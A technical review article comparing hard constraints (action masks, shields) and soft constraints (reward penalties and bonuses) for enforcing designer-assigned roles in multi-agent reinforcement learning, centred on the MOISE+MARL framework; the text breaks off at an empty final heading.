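# Hard and soft organisational constraints in multi-agent reinforcement learning: enforcing roles or rewarding adherence

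## Background: teams that learn, and the roles given to them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents, such as robots or game characters, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. The setting is cooperative when every agent receives the same reward for the team's performance.

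A designer can leave such a team to find its own division of labour, or can give each agent a role, which describes the actions the designer expects of it in each situation. A role often comes with missions, which are sets of goals for the agent to pursue. The designer can enforce a role with a hard constraint, which removes out-of-role actions from the agent's choices, or encourage it with a soft constraint, which leaves every action available but adds penalties or bonuses to the reward. This choice affects how well the team can learn to perform and how often an agent violates its role, both during and after training.

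Few writers on learning agents have framed the choice between hard and soft constraints in terms of roles, and most of them belong to one research group. Soulé, Jamont and colleagues (2025) present the group's framework, MOISE+MARL, in *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. It combines an organisational model from 2002 with the standard mathematical model of a cooperative team. This section explains both models, as well as an older debate about norms for software agents that gave rise to the hard and soft options.

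### Learning by trial and error

A reinforcement learning agent repeatedly observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, which may be zero most of the time. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to an action, and learning means changing the policy so that the total reward grows. No one shows the agent the right action. For example, a warehouse robot that earns a point for each parcel it delivers has to discover that a left turn forty steps earlier contributed to earning the point.

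Q-learning, a classic method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each step the agent corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that followed, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ open to the agent there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant reward count for less, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the next situation is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The bracket comes to 1 + 4.5 − 2 = 3.5, and the estimate rises to 2.35. Policy gradient methods instead adjust the action probabilities of a neural network directly, making the actions that preceded high returns more likely. With either kind of method, a designer can influence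 the result by shortening the list of actions, as hard constraints do, or by altering r, as soft constraints do.

An agent that always took the action with the highest current estimate would keep repeating its early guesses, so learning methods make it explore, most simply by having it pick a random action a small fraction of the time. For teams, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) also raises the question of how coordinated the exploration should be. Some manoeuvres earn a reward only if two agents attempt them together. If each agent independently explores on 5% of its steps, both explore on the same step only once in 400 steps on average. Multi-Agent Variational Exploration (MAVEN) addresses this by drawing a single random variable at the start of an episode and making every agent's action values depend on it, so the whole team explores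 jointly until the episode ends. Other methods add a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Amato is cautious about such additions because an extra reward that fits the problem badly can make the team perform worse than it would without one.

### A team with partial views

The standard model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. For two robots in a warehouse, the components in Amato's definition are as follows:

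- a set of agents, here the two robots;
- a set of states, each of which fixes where both robots and all the parcels really are, with a probability for each possible starting state;
- a set of actions for each agent (one action from each agent makes up a joint action);
- a transition function, T(s, **a**, s′), which gives the probability that joint action **a** turns state s into state s′;
- a reward function, R(s, **a**), which yields one number for the whole team;
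- a set of observations for each agent, such as the images its own camera can deliver;
- an observation function, which gives the probability of each combination of observations after a joint action and the state it led to;
- a horizon, the number of steps before the episode ends, and the discount factor γ (most uses need only one of these).

All the agents act at once, each on its own information. Since no agent sees the true state, it usually helps an agent to remember its past actions and observations, and its policy then maps that whole history to an action. The agents' policies together form the joint policy, and the best joint policy has the highest expected total reward from the start. In the most common arrangement, the training algorithm can use any available information, including the true state and the other agents' policies, but after training each agent can use only what it has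 seen for itself. Soulé and colleagues use a simpler version of the model, in which a policy depends only on the latest observation. This leaves fewer policies to search, though Amato warns that policies without memory can be arbitrarily worse than policies with it.

The number of possible joint policies grows very quickly with the size of the problem. Suppose two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, over three steps. Each agent can have 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different observation histories, and a policy assigns an action to each, so there are 2⁷ = 128 policies per agent and 128² = 16,384 joint policies. With four agents, four actions, five observations and histories of ten steps, the number of joint policies, by Amato's count, has more than 23 million digits. Solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP optimally is NEXP-complete, which in practice means that the worst-case effort grows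 doubly exponentially. Learning methods do not enumerate policies, and they settle for good policies rather than optimal ones, but the size of the search space explains why researchers look for structure to impose.

Roles are one such structure, and a team can learn them. RODE, a 2021 method that Amato reviews, groups actions by their effects on the environment and on other agents, treats each group as a role, and trains a selector that gives every agent a role at regular intervals. Until the next selection, the agent chooses only among that role's actions. These roles are learned from data, and a designer may not recognise them as jobs. A designer who assigns the roles knows beforehand what each one is for and can check whether the agent keeps to it.

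### The MOISE+ model of an organisation

Assigned roles have a longer history in the study of multi-agent systems, mostly with agents that people program rather than agents that learn. Abbas, Shaheen and Amin (2015), in *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems*, divide that field into two schools. Agent-centred designers write the individual agents and let the global pattern emerge, as it does in an ant colony. To make the system more predictable, organisation-centred designers specify the pattern first, borrowing notions such as "manager" from human firms, and leave open how each agent carries out its part.

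Specifying an organisation can also slow agents down. In *An Investigation of the Advantages of Organization-Centered Multi-Agent Systems*, Jensen (2010) built an organisation-centred and an agent-centred version of a team for the video game Bomberman. The organisation-centred version had clearer code, but its exploring agent had to wait for the organisation's software to issue its next goal, while the agent-centred version moved on without waiting. This is one programmer's experience with one game, and the delay came more from the software than from the idea of a role.

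Jensen used MOISE+, the model that MOISE+MARL later adopted. *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2002) introduced MOISE+ with a football team as the running example. An organisation in MOISE+ has three specifications.

The structural specification defines roles, links and groups. A role is a set of constraints that an agent ought to follow once it accepts the role. Roles can inherit from one another. For example, an attacker has the properties of a player and adds some of its own. Links specify who may know about whom, who may communicate with whom, and who has authority over whom. Authority implies communication, which implies acquaintance. Groups gather roles and fix how many agents may fill each. The football team is well formed if it has one defence group, one attack group, one leader and one or two coaches.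 An agent may hold two roles only if the designer has declared them compatible, as with the leader, who may also play as a back.

The functional specification describes what the team should achieve. It is a tree with a global goal at the root, here scoring, and plans that break each goal into smaller ones to be achieved in sequence, as alternatives or in parallel. To score, the team first brings the ball to midfield, then into the attacking field, then shoots. A mission is a set of these goals that one agent commits to. In one mission, the agent gets the ball on the left of midfield and then passes it to the left attacker. The agent starts this mission only after the ball has reached midfield.

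The deontic specification (named after the branch of logic that deals with duty and permission) links roles to missions. An entry such as `obl(middle, m2, Any)` obliges whoever plays the midfield role to commit to mission m2 at any time, while a `per` entry only permits it. In the example, the goalkeeper has permission for the root mission and so can launch the attack, after which the other players' obligations take effect.

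Soulé and colleagues carry only part of this over into learning. They keep roles, missions, permissions and obligations. They leave out links and compatibilities because they consider these inherent in the roles, and they leave out plans because they consider them covered by goals and missions. They also add "guides" that turn roles and goals into training signals.

Hübner and colleagues use sets to explain the purpose of an organisational structure. Let E be every behaviour possible in the environment, P the behaviours that serve the system's purpose, and S the behaviours that the structure allows. A good structure leaves the agents with a set, E ∩ S, that is closer to P than E was. But the definitions don't guarantee that S contains the best behaviours in P, so a designer who defines the roles badly may exclude them. How much that matters depends on whether agents can leave S, which Hübner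 and colleagues don't address. They regard the agents as autonomous and explicitly leave aside how an agent will or won't follow the norms.

### Regimentation and enforcement

Research on norms for software agents describes two ways to get agents to follow them. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) credits Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot with first drawing the distinction in this setting. Regimentation makes it impossible for agents to violate a norm, while regulation, which most of the literature calls enforcement, leaves violation possible but gives agents a reason to avoid it. Noriega and colleagues add that a rule no agent can break seems more like a law of physics than a norm.

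Hübner (2009), in *Organisation Oriented Programming with Moise+ at the system and agent levels*, gives two everyday examples. A system regiments its protocol if it discards every message not in the agreed format. A university that expects a master's thesis within two years can only watch for late theses and decide on a sanction. The MOISE+ software regiments some matters, such as role adoption. An agent can adopt a role only if the role belongs to the group, a place is free, and the role is compatible with those the agent already holds.

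Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish precisely between regimentation and enforcement. They represent the agents' options as a game tree and mark some positions as violations. Regimentation deletes the branches that lead to those positions. Enforcement keeps the tree but changes the payoffs at its ends so that some lawful outcome gives the agent a higher payoff than the best unlawful one. In their example, a robot arm must not move a block that has another block on top of it. The forbidden move initially has a payoff of 1 and the lawful move a payoff of 0. Regimentation removes the forbidden move, while enforcement swaps the two payoffs, which leaves the violation possible but irrational.

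Grossi and colleagues report arguments on each side, which they describe as common assumptions that researchers seldom study formally. Regimentation makes a system predictable and protects against agents that reason badly. But the people who write the norms also reason imperfectly, and an agent that can break a rule can respond to circumstances they did not foresee. And some norms cannot be regimented at all. Noriega and colleagues observe that a bank's computer can refuse to let an account go overdrawn, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds.

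Grossi and colleagues describe a device between the two, which they call a retarded precondition. The system lets the action go ahead, inspects the result, and undoes it if it is unacceptable. For example, if the norm forbids throwing a six, strict regimentation would have to ban every throw, while a rollback lets the player throw and undoes only the sixes.

In human societies, someone must impose sanctions and needs a reason to do so, and Grossi and colleagues show how each layer of enforcers requires its own norms. Learning teams mostly avoid this problem because, in MARL, the designer writes penalties into the reward function, and each penalty applies whenever its condition holds. However, the agents in these game trees know their payoffs, while a learning agent has to find out what penalty a violation brings, usually by committing violations.

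"Enforcement" has conflicting meanings. In the literature on norms it refers to the soft option, but people who write about learning agents commonly say a role is enforced when the agent cannot leave it, which the norms literature calls regimentation. The terms "hard constraint" and "soft constraint" avoid this ambiguity. Amato likewise classifies safe learning methods as soft if they bound a policy's expected cost, since individual violations remain possible, and as hard if they block unsafe actions at every step.

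### Two robots and a choice

A small example with two warehouse robots helps compare the options. One robot's role is to fetch goods from the shelves, and the other's is to pack them. On each round, each robot either keeps to its role or leaves it to do the other's job. They choose at the same time and share a single reward. If both keep to their roles, the team earns 8. If both leave their roles, the team earns 10, because each happens to be better placed for the other's work. If only one leaves its role, both robots are fetching or both are packing, so no order goes out and the team earns 0.

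| | Packer keeps to its role | Packer leaves its role |
|---|---|---|
| **Fetcher keeps to its role** | 8 | 0 |
| **Fetcher leaves its role** | 0 | 10 |

The designer drew up the roles without knowing about the 10. Should leaving the role be forbidden, or merely charged for?

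## How a role becomes a limit on learning

In MOISE+MARL, the warehouse designer specifies once which actions belong to each role. The designer can then have the framework remove all other actions, penalise them, or combine the two.

The same group's earlier method, described in *A MARL-based Approach for Easing MAS Organization Engineering* (Soulé, Jamont and colleagues, 2025), enforces roles only by restricting which actions an agent can take. At each step, it computes a set of authorised actions from the agent's history, and the agent chooses from that set. In their example, an agent in the "follower" role that has received an order may carry it out or do nothing. The group warns that such limits might keep the learning algorithm from finding a joint policy that earns the designer's minimum reward. MOISE+MARL keeps the authorised sets but also modifies the reward, and it adds a number,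 the constraint hardness, that sets how strictly a role binds.

### The three guides

The guides that Soulé and colleagues add to MOISE+ are three functions, two for roles and one for goals.

The role action guide describes the role itself. It takes the agent's history h (its observations and actions so far) and its latest observation ω, and returns the actions that the role permits in that situation, together with a hardness between 0 and 1:

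rag(h, ω) = (permitted actions, ch)

For example, when the fetching robot is carrying goods and sees the packing bench, the guide might permit "put down" and "drive away" but not "pack". The hardness is 1 unless the designer sets it lower. The definition assigns a hardness to each permitted action, but the rest of the formalism uses a single value per step.

A role can depend on the whole history, which the guide receives, while the agent's policy in this model uses only the latest observation. Suppose the packing robot should scan a box and then seal it, and the box looks the same before and after the scan. A policy without memory cannot distinguish the two moments. A hard role makes up for the missing memory by allowing only "scan" at first and only "seal" afterwards. A soft role penalises sealing at the first moment and scanning at the second, but a policy that treats both moments alike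 cannot always avoid the penalty.

The role reward guide, rrg(h, ω, a), adds a fixed penalty to the reward if action a lies outside the set that the role action guide permits, and adds 0 otherwise. Because the penalty goes into the team's shared reward, the packer's reward also falls when the fetcher violates its role, even if the packer followed its own.

The goal reward guide, grg(h), adds a bonus if the history contains a sequence of observations and actions characteristic of the goal, such as picking up an item and then arriving at the bench. The history never loses entries, so under a literal reading of the definition, the agent receives the bonus again on each of its later turns. Its total bonus is therefore much larger if it reaches the goal early.

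A second group of functions, the linkers, connects the guides to the organisation. One linker assigns each agent a role, another attaches a role action guide or a role reward guide to each role, and a third attaches a goal reward guide to each goal. In the paper, agents and roles are matched one-to-one, so two fetching robots would need two roles. However, the sample code in the public MOISE+MARL repository gives one role to two agents.

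### Writing a role as a pattern

A designer cannot list every history in which a rule should apply. With five possible observations and four actions, each step has 20 observation–action pairs, so ten steps have 20¹⁰ possible histories, or about ten trillion. The designer can instead write a short program that examines the history, or use a trajectory pattern, a notation similar to the search patterns programmers use on text.

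To use patterns, the designer first gives every observation and action a label. A pattern then consists of labels in square brackets, followed by the minimum and maximum number of repetitions, with an asterisk for "no maximum". Soulé and colleagues give this example:

[o1, a1, [o2, a2]⟨0,2⟩]⟨1,*⟩

In the warehouse, o1 could stand for "shelf within reach", a1 for "pick up", o2 for "aisle clear" and a2 for "drive forward". The inner bracket means that the robot drives forward along a clear aisle zero to two times. The outer bracket means that the whole sequence of a pick-up and any driving after it occurs at least once. The pattern fits a pick-up alone, a pick-up followed by one or two drives, or several such sequences in a row.

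Soulé and colleagues define a matching history as one that contains such a sequence at least once. Under that definition, the maximum of two drives excludes nothing, because a pick-up followed by three drives still contains a pick-up followed by two. The maximum would matter if the pattern had to match the entire history, which seems to be how the software works. A sample rule in the MOISE+MARL repository uses the pattern `[#any,#any](0,*)[o1,a1](1,1)` together with the latest observation `o2`. The first bracket accepts any number of arbitrary steps, and the second requires one step with `o1` and `a1`. The first bracket would be unnecessary if the software searched for a match anywhere in the history.

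With the warehouse labels, the sample rule applies when the robot has just picked up an item and now sees a clear aisle. The role then permits a1 and a2, so the robot may pick up another item or drive forward. A goal pattern of the same form would match only on the step that completes the goal, so the robot would receive the bonus once per completion.

Patterns also make it easy to leave gaps. If no rule covers a situation, a hard role leaves the agent with no permitted action. Soulé and colleagues wrote the roles in their experiments to cover all observations, which they acknowledge is a possible source of bias.

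### One step of training

The formalism describes agents that act in turn, although the standard Dec-POMDP has them act at once. With n agents, a training step runs as follows:

1. At step t, the turn goes to agent i = t mod n. With two robots, one acts on even steps and the other on odd steps.
2. The software looks up the agent's role and the missions that the role permits or obliges at that time.
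3. The agent receives its observation ωₜ, and the role action guide returns the permitted set Aₜ and the hardness chₜ.
4. The software draws a random number of at least 0 and less than 1. If the number is below chₜ, the agent must choose from Aₜ. If not, it may choose from the full set of actions, A.
5. The action changes the environment and produces the ordinary task reward. The software adds any mission bonuses and any penalty for leaving the role.
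6. The turn passes to the next agent.

The group's software does this in a wrapper, a layer of code around the simulated environment. The wrapper applies an action mask, which gives forbidden actions zero probability before the agent chooses. It also alters the reward before the learning algorithm receives it. Designers can therefore use standard learning algorithms without rewriting them.

### The modified value function

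The value of a state is the total reward that the team can expect from that state onwards if it follows a given joint policy. With the guides included, and with the two action sets arranged as in the steps above, it becomes:

V(sₜ) = Σₐ πᵢ(aₜ | ωₜ) Σₛ T(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) [ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + Σₘ vₘ(t) · grgₘ(hₜ₊₁) / (1 − p + ε) + (1 − chₜ) · rrg(hₜ, ωₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) ]

The first sum runs over the actions open to the agent. These are the actions in Aₜ with probability chₜ and those in A with probability 1 − chₜ. The second sum runs over the possible next states. Inside the bracket, R is the ordinary reward, and the final V is the value when the next agent takes its turn. The formula has no discount factor, so it assumes that episodes end.

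The sum over m adds the bonuses for the agent's missions. The factor vₘ(t) is 1 while mission m is in force and 0 otherwise, and grgₘ adds the bonuses for the mission's goals, each with a weight the designer chooses. The number p is 1 for an obligation and 0 for a permission, and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the robots complete an order worth 8. On the same step, the fetcher receives a bonus of 2 for reaching a goal of a permitted mission, but also a penalty of −5 because the action it used was outside its role. If the hardness is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, the reward for the step is 8 + 2/1.01 − 0.5 × 5, or about 7.48.

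The formula in the proceedings doesn't match the text around it. As printed, the agent chooses from the full set A when the random number is below chₜ, and from the permitted set Aₜ otherwise. Soulé and colleagues describe the reverse in the text. The text must be right, because the random number is always below 1, so at a hardness of 1 the printed formula would let the agent choose any action. It would also multiply the penalty by 1 − 1 = 0, so the strictest possible role would have no effect.

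The second discrepancy is in the penalty, which the text weights by the hardness and the formula weights by 1 minus the hardness. Here the formula makes more sense. If the text were right, a role with a hardness of 0 would neither remove actions nor penalise them, and the penalty would have its full weight only at a hardness of 1, where the agent cannot commit a violation. The preprint by Soulé and colleagues also contains both discrepancies.

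The group's code supports the formula for a hardness of 1. According to the documentation for mma_wrapper, the Python package that implements the framework, only soft constraints change the reward, so a role with that hardness brings no penalty. But the package counts a constraint as soft if its weight lies strictly between −1 and 1, whereas hardness in the paper runs from 0 to 1, so an intermediate value may not mean the same in both.

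### Hardness of 0, 1 and in between

A later application uses no intermediate values. In *Streamlining Resilient Kubernetes Autoscaling with Multi-Agent Systems*, Soulé, Jamont and colleagues (2025) train agents to manage Kubernetes, a system that runs online services as sets of identical copies. Each agent picks a service and adds up to three copies, removes up to three, or makes no change. These seven options for each of the four services in the test cluster give 28 possible actions. The "Bottleneck Manager" role limits an agent to a particular group of connected services. If the group contained only one service, the role would permit 7 of the 28 actions.

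In this application, ch is either 0 or 1, with 1 as the default. At 1, the agent can choose only authorised actions. At 0, it can try any action, and it receives a bonus if the action was authorised or a penalty if it was not. These settings match the two extremes of the general formula, a mask without a penalty and a full penalty without a mask, except that the role reward guide has no bonus.

Between the extremes, the agent is confined to its role on some steps and free on others. The probability of a free step is 1 − ch, and the software makes a new draw every time, so the chance that k steps in a row contain no free step is chᵏ. For 100 of an agent's own steps, this gives:

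| Hardness | Free steps expected in 100 | Chance of no free step in 100 | Weight of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 50 | about 10⁻³⁰ | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.00003 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At a hardness of 0.9, the agent would stay confined throughout only about three in every 100,000 runs of 100 steps. Even at 0.9999, a training run of a million steps would contain about 100 free steps.

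On a free step, the agent may still choose an action within its role, so not every free step is a violation. If it leaves the role on a fifth of its free steps, a hardness of 0.9 leads to violations on 2% of all steps, and the chance of 100 steps without a violation is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. An intermediate hardness therefore limits the expected violation rate to at most 1 − ch, which may be enough if violations are merely inefficient. Guaranteeing that a particular violation never happens requires a hardness of exactly 1.

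Raising the hardness also reduces the effect of each remaining violation on the team's reward. With a penalty of −5, a violation lowers the reward by 5 at a hardness of 0 but by only 0.5 at a hardness of 0.9. At a hardness of 0.9, an agent that left its role at every opportunity would do so on a tenth of its steps, lowering the reward by an average of 0.05 per step. In general, the expected loss per step for such an agent is (1 − ch)² times the penalty, where ch is the hardness. A designer who raises the hardness from 0 to 0.9 has to make the penalty ten times as large to keep the loss per violation the same.

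Intermediate hardness also makes it rare for a team to leave its roles together, because each agent gets its own random draw. In the warehouse, leaving the roles helps only if both robots do it on the same round. At a hardness of 0.9, each robot is free on one round in ten, but both are free on only one round in a hundred. If a free robot leaves its role, nine times out of ten the other has to stay in its own, and the team gets no reward. The robots would have little chance to discover the outcome worth 10, and even if they did, neither could rely on the other being free to repeat it.

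### Why missions are always soft

Only roles can be hard constraints. The framework attaches a goal reward guide to every goal, and this guide can change the agent's reward but cannot remove any actions. The agent can therefore ignore a mission, whatever the designer calls it.

Permitted and obligatory missions differ in the factor 1 / (1 − p + ε), which multiplies a goal's bonus. Soulé and colleagues require only that ε be positive. If ε is 0.01, the factor is 1/1.01, or about 0.99, for a permission (p = 0) and 1/0.01, or 100, for an obligation (p = 1). A goal with a bonus of 2 is then worth about 2 under a permission and 200 under an obligation. In the warehouse, the team earns 200 in 25 rounds of keeping to its roles, so an obligation can easily outweigh the task it is meant to serve.

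The size of that gap depends only on ε, because an obligation counts (1 + ε)/ε times as much as a permission. This ratio is 101 if ε is 0.01, 11 if ε is 0.1, and 2 if ε is 1. A designer would do well to choose ε as carefully as the bonus itself, even though it looks like a safeguard against division by zero.

These weights change what the deontic terms mean. Permission ordinarily gives no reason to act, but here an agent earns a bonus for completing a permitted mission. It earns no bonus for a mission that its role neither permits nor obliges, though it may still pursue that mission's goals if its role leaves the necessary actions available. Soulé and colleagues use a stricter meaning of obligation when they infer an organisation from the behaviour of trained agents. There, an agent has an obligation if it achieves the goals of one mission and no others during the relevant period. The training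 formula does not rule out other goals.

The missions in the Kubernetes application also work through the reward. Soulé and colleagues give the agent responsible for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic, a bonus if the cluster still answers a set percentage of requests. The Bottleneck Manager's mission subtracts the number of queued requests from that agent's reward. Neither mission forbids its agent from letting queues grow.

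A mission can also conflict with a hard role. Suppose the designer obliges the fetcher to pack one urgent parcel itself, but its role excludes packing with a hardness of 1. The bonus for meeting this obligation is 100 times the usual size, but the robot will never earn it, however long it trains, because the mask blocks packing. If the role were soft, the robot could pack the parcel, take the penalty and collect the bonus.

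## The case for enforcing roles

In the example of the urgent parcel, a hard role makes the fetching robot miss a bonus. But the same kind of mask can stop the robot from driving into the packer, from the first step of training. A penalty applies only after the agent has taken a forbidden action, and even an agent that has learned the penalty perfectly keeps leaving its role while it explores. Suppose it picks a random action on 5% of its steps, and one of its ten actions is forbidden. Over a million steps of training, it will take that action about 5,000 times. If each occasion could break a robot or injure someone, the designer needs a method that blocks the action entirely.

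Enforcing roles is also useful when violations are harmless. If the designer already knows that the packer should not fetch, the packer wastes every step it spends learning this. Enforcing the role rules out fetching from the start, which leaves the agent with fewer options to compare.

### How a mask changes the policy

A policy network usually produces one number per action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

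π(a) = exp(lₐ) / Σ_b exp(l_b)

A softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three actions into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the role forbids the first action, the mask sets its logit to minus infinity before the softmax, so its probability becomes 0 and the other two rise to 0.731 and 0.269. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) describes masking this way. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, use a very large negative number, such as −10⁸, which has practically the same effect.

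The mask also changes what the agent learns. In a simple policy gradient method, each logit moves in proportion to the return multiplied by a gradient. The gradient is 1 minus the action's probability for the chosen action, and minus the action's probability for every other. If the agent chooses the second action, the numbers are:

| | First action (forbidden) | Second action (chosen) | Third action |
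|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability without the mask** | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| **Gradient without the mask** | −0.665 | 0.755 | −0.090 |
| **Probability with the mask** | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| **Gradient with the mask** | 0 | 0.269 | −0.269 |

No gradient flows to the forbidden logit because the mask replaces it with a constant. Huang and Ontañón prove that the result is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The gradient is no longer correct if the programmer's code chooses actions from the masked probabilities but computes the update from the unmasked ones. The forbidden logit would then receive the −0.665 in the table, although the agent could not have chosen that action.

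*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out a side effect of the zero gradient. Training makes permitted actions less likely when they turn out badly, but the agent never learns to avoid forbidden ones, which matters if someone later removes the mask.

Value-based methods such as Q-learning need the mask in two places. The agent must choose from the permitted actions, even when it explores at random, and the maximum in the update must cover only the actions permitted in the next situation. *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (Ali, Tirel and Hashim, 2025) does both by setting the Q-values of infeasible actions to minus infinity. In the earlier Q-learning example, a best next estimate of 5 raised the current estimate from 2 to 2.35. If the 5 belongs to a forbidden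 action and the best permitted action has an estimate of 3, the new estimate should be only 2.17. Experience would not correct the mistake, because the agent never takes the forbidden action and so never updates the estimate of 5.

### A smaller search

Three agents with ten actions each have 10³ = 1,000 joint actions. If their roles limit each agent to four actions, 4³ = 64 remain. The reduction grows with team size. For ten agents, the same limits cut ten billion joint actions to about a million.

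Some single agents also face very long lists of actions. Huang and Ontañón cite the video game Dota 2, in which an agent has 1,837,080 possible actions, most of them invalid at any given moment. In their experiments with a simpler strategy game, the agent must select one of its units by location. The largest map has 576 locations, and usually only two of them hold a unit it can command, so a random choice succeeds about once in 288 attempts. With a mask on locations, the agent learned the task even on this map, while agents that relied on penalties rarely earned any reward.

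Ali and colleagues model an assembly line where software repeatedly assigns tasks to workstations. With three workstations and five tasks, there are 15 possible pairings, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. If each task can go to at most one workstation, 4⁵ = 1,024 remain. They then make each workstation a separate agent. A workstation with room for two tasks has only 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 choices, and its mask removes those that would break a deadline, use missing resources or start a task too early.

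But two workstations can still choose the same task, because each mask covers only one agent. When the combined choice is infeasible, the software takes the agents in random order and applies the first one's choice to a simulated copy of the factory. It then computes the next agent's mask from that copy, so a task one workstation has taken is no longer available to the others. This check has to be centralised, so the agents are not fully independent even after training.

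### Actions that are rarely allowed

Many roles permit an action only at particular moments. For example, a packer may seal a box only after scanning it, so early in training most of its attempts to seal bring a penalty. Because the agent's neural network uses many of the same internal features in every situation, learning not to seal at the wrong moments also makes the agent less likely to seal at the right moment, which it may not have reached yet.

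Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give the example of a corridor that leads to a staircase. "Descend" achieves nothing in the corridor, and by the time the agent arrives at the stairs it has almost stopped trying it. They prove that the action's probability in the first situation where it is valid is at most

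e^(−K) / n

where n is the number of actions and K is the suppression that has built up during training. With ten actions and K = 5, the probability is at most 0.0007, or about one attempt in 1,500. Rewarding the agent for varied behaviour keeps the probability above zero but makes learning less efficient. A mask prevents this kind of suppression, because the action receives no gradient at the moments when it is forbidden.

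The proof covers policies that are linear in a set of shared features, and it holds under two conditions. First, the network must represent visited and unvisited situations similarly. Zabounidis and colleagues measured correlations of 0.4 to 0.8 between such representations in deep networks. Second, the invalid action must be worse than some valid one in every situation the agent has visited. Opening a door that isn't there meets this condition, but an out-of-role action may be useful, as when both warehouse robots swap jobs. However, a penalty large enough to deter such an action also makes it worse than staying in the role, so it can create the conditions for suppression.

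### From masks to shields

A mask that checks each action against a list can act too late. For example, forbidding a car to drive over a cliff is useless if the car is already going too fast to stop. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning to deal with this problem. A shield monitors actions and blocks or replaces any that would break a stated safety rule or could make a later violation unavoidable.

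To build a shield, the designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always hold or happen next, and supplies a simplified model of the environment. The software treats the rule and the model as a game in which the environment may make any move the model allows. It finds the states from which the agent can keep to the rule forever, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the agent in those states.

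One example is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in up to two litres per second and must stay open for at least three seconds, during which there might be no outflow. Opening the valve at 95 litres breaks no rule immediately, but the tank could need to hold 101 litres three seconds later, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, so the learning algorithm treats the list as a mask. It differs from an ordinary mask in how the software produces the list. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose from all its actions and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. This works even with a fully trained agent that has no information about the shield. During training, the designer can penalise the agent for its original choice or credit that choice with the reward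 the replacement earned. Either way, the agent may still propose unsafe actions after training, so the shield must stay in place.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields always leave at least one action available and block only actions that could, under the model, lead to a violation of a safety rule. The same method can enforce a role, because a role's rule, such as "never seal a box before scanning it", can also be a safety rule.

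### Shields for a team

In a team, the safety of one agent's action often depends on what the others do. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) first tried a centralised shield, which checks the joint action. If two agents are about to collide, the shield changes as few of their actions as possible and penalises the agents whose actions it changed. The computation needed to build this shield grows exponentially with the number of agents, and on the paper's grid maps it could not be built for more than two agents.

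Their second design, the factored shield, divides the map into blocks with one shield each. To cross a border, an agent must request to leave one shield and join the next, and it stays where it is if either request fails. With four agents in two navigation tasks, this design prevented every collision over 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, the agents collided about 207 times in the first task and 14,419 times in the second. In the second task, however, the unshielded agents earned more reward despite their collisions.

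Both designs compare several agents' actions before any takes effect. Giving each agent its own mask avoids this comparison but can be very restrictive. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. If each mask has to be safe whatever the other agent does, both must forbid 1. The team is left with (0, 0), although (1, 0) and (0, 1) are also safe.

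Adalat and colleagues solve this with contracts, in which each agent's mask enforces a commitment that the others can rely on. If the second agent must always choose 0, the first agent's mask can safely allow both options. In one of their test environments, two "holders" stand on plates that keep doors open while a "runner" passes through, and the runner must always have a way back. Without commitments, the runner's mask has to keep it out of the doorways. If the holders' masks keep them on their plates, the runner can cross.

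A binding limit on one agent can give another more freedom, which is a strong argument for hard roles in particular. If a holder cannot leave its plate, the runner can rely on it to stay. A penalty for leaving would not offer the same assurance, because the holder could accept the penalty and leave.

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) describes an earlier method in which agents can rely on one another only in a fixed order, without circular dependencies. Adalat and colleagues' software checks all the commitments together before training, so two agents can each depend on the other. In the largest environments, it examined up to 12,001 sets of commitments and certified up to 390 as safe. During training, it chooses among the certified sets according to the reward they bring.

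### When a role permits nothing

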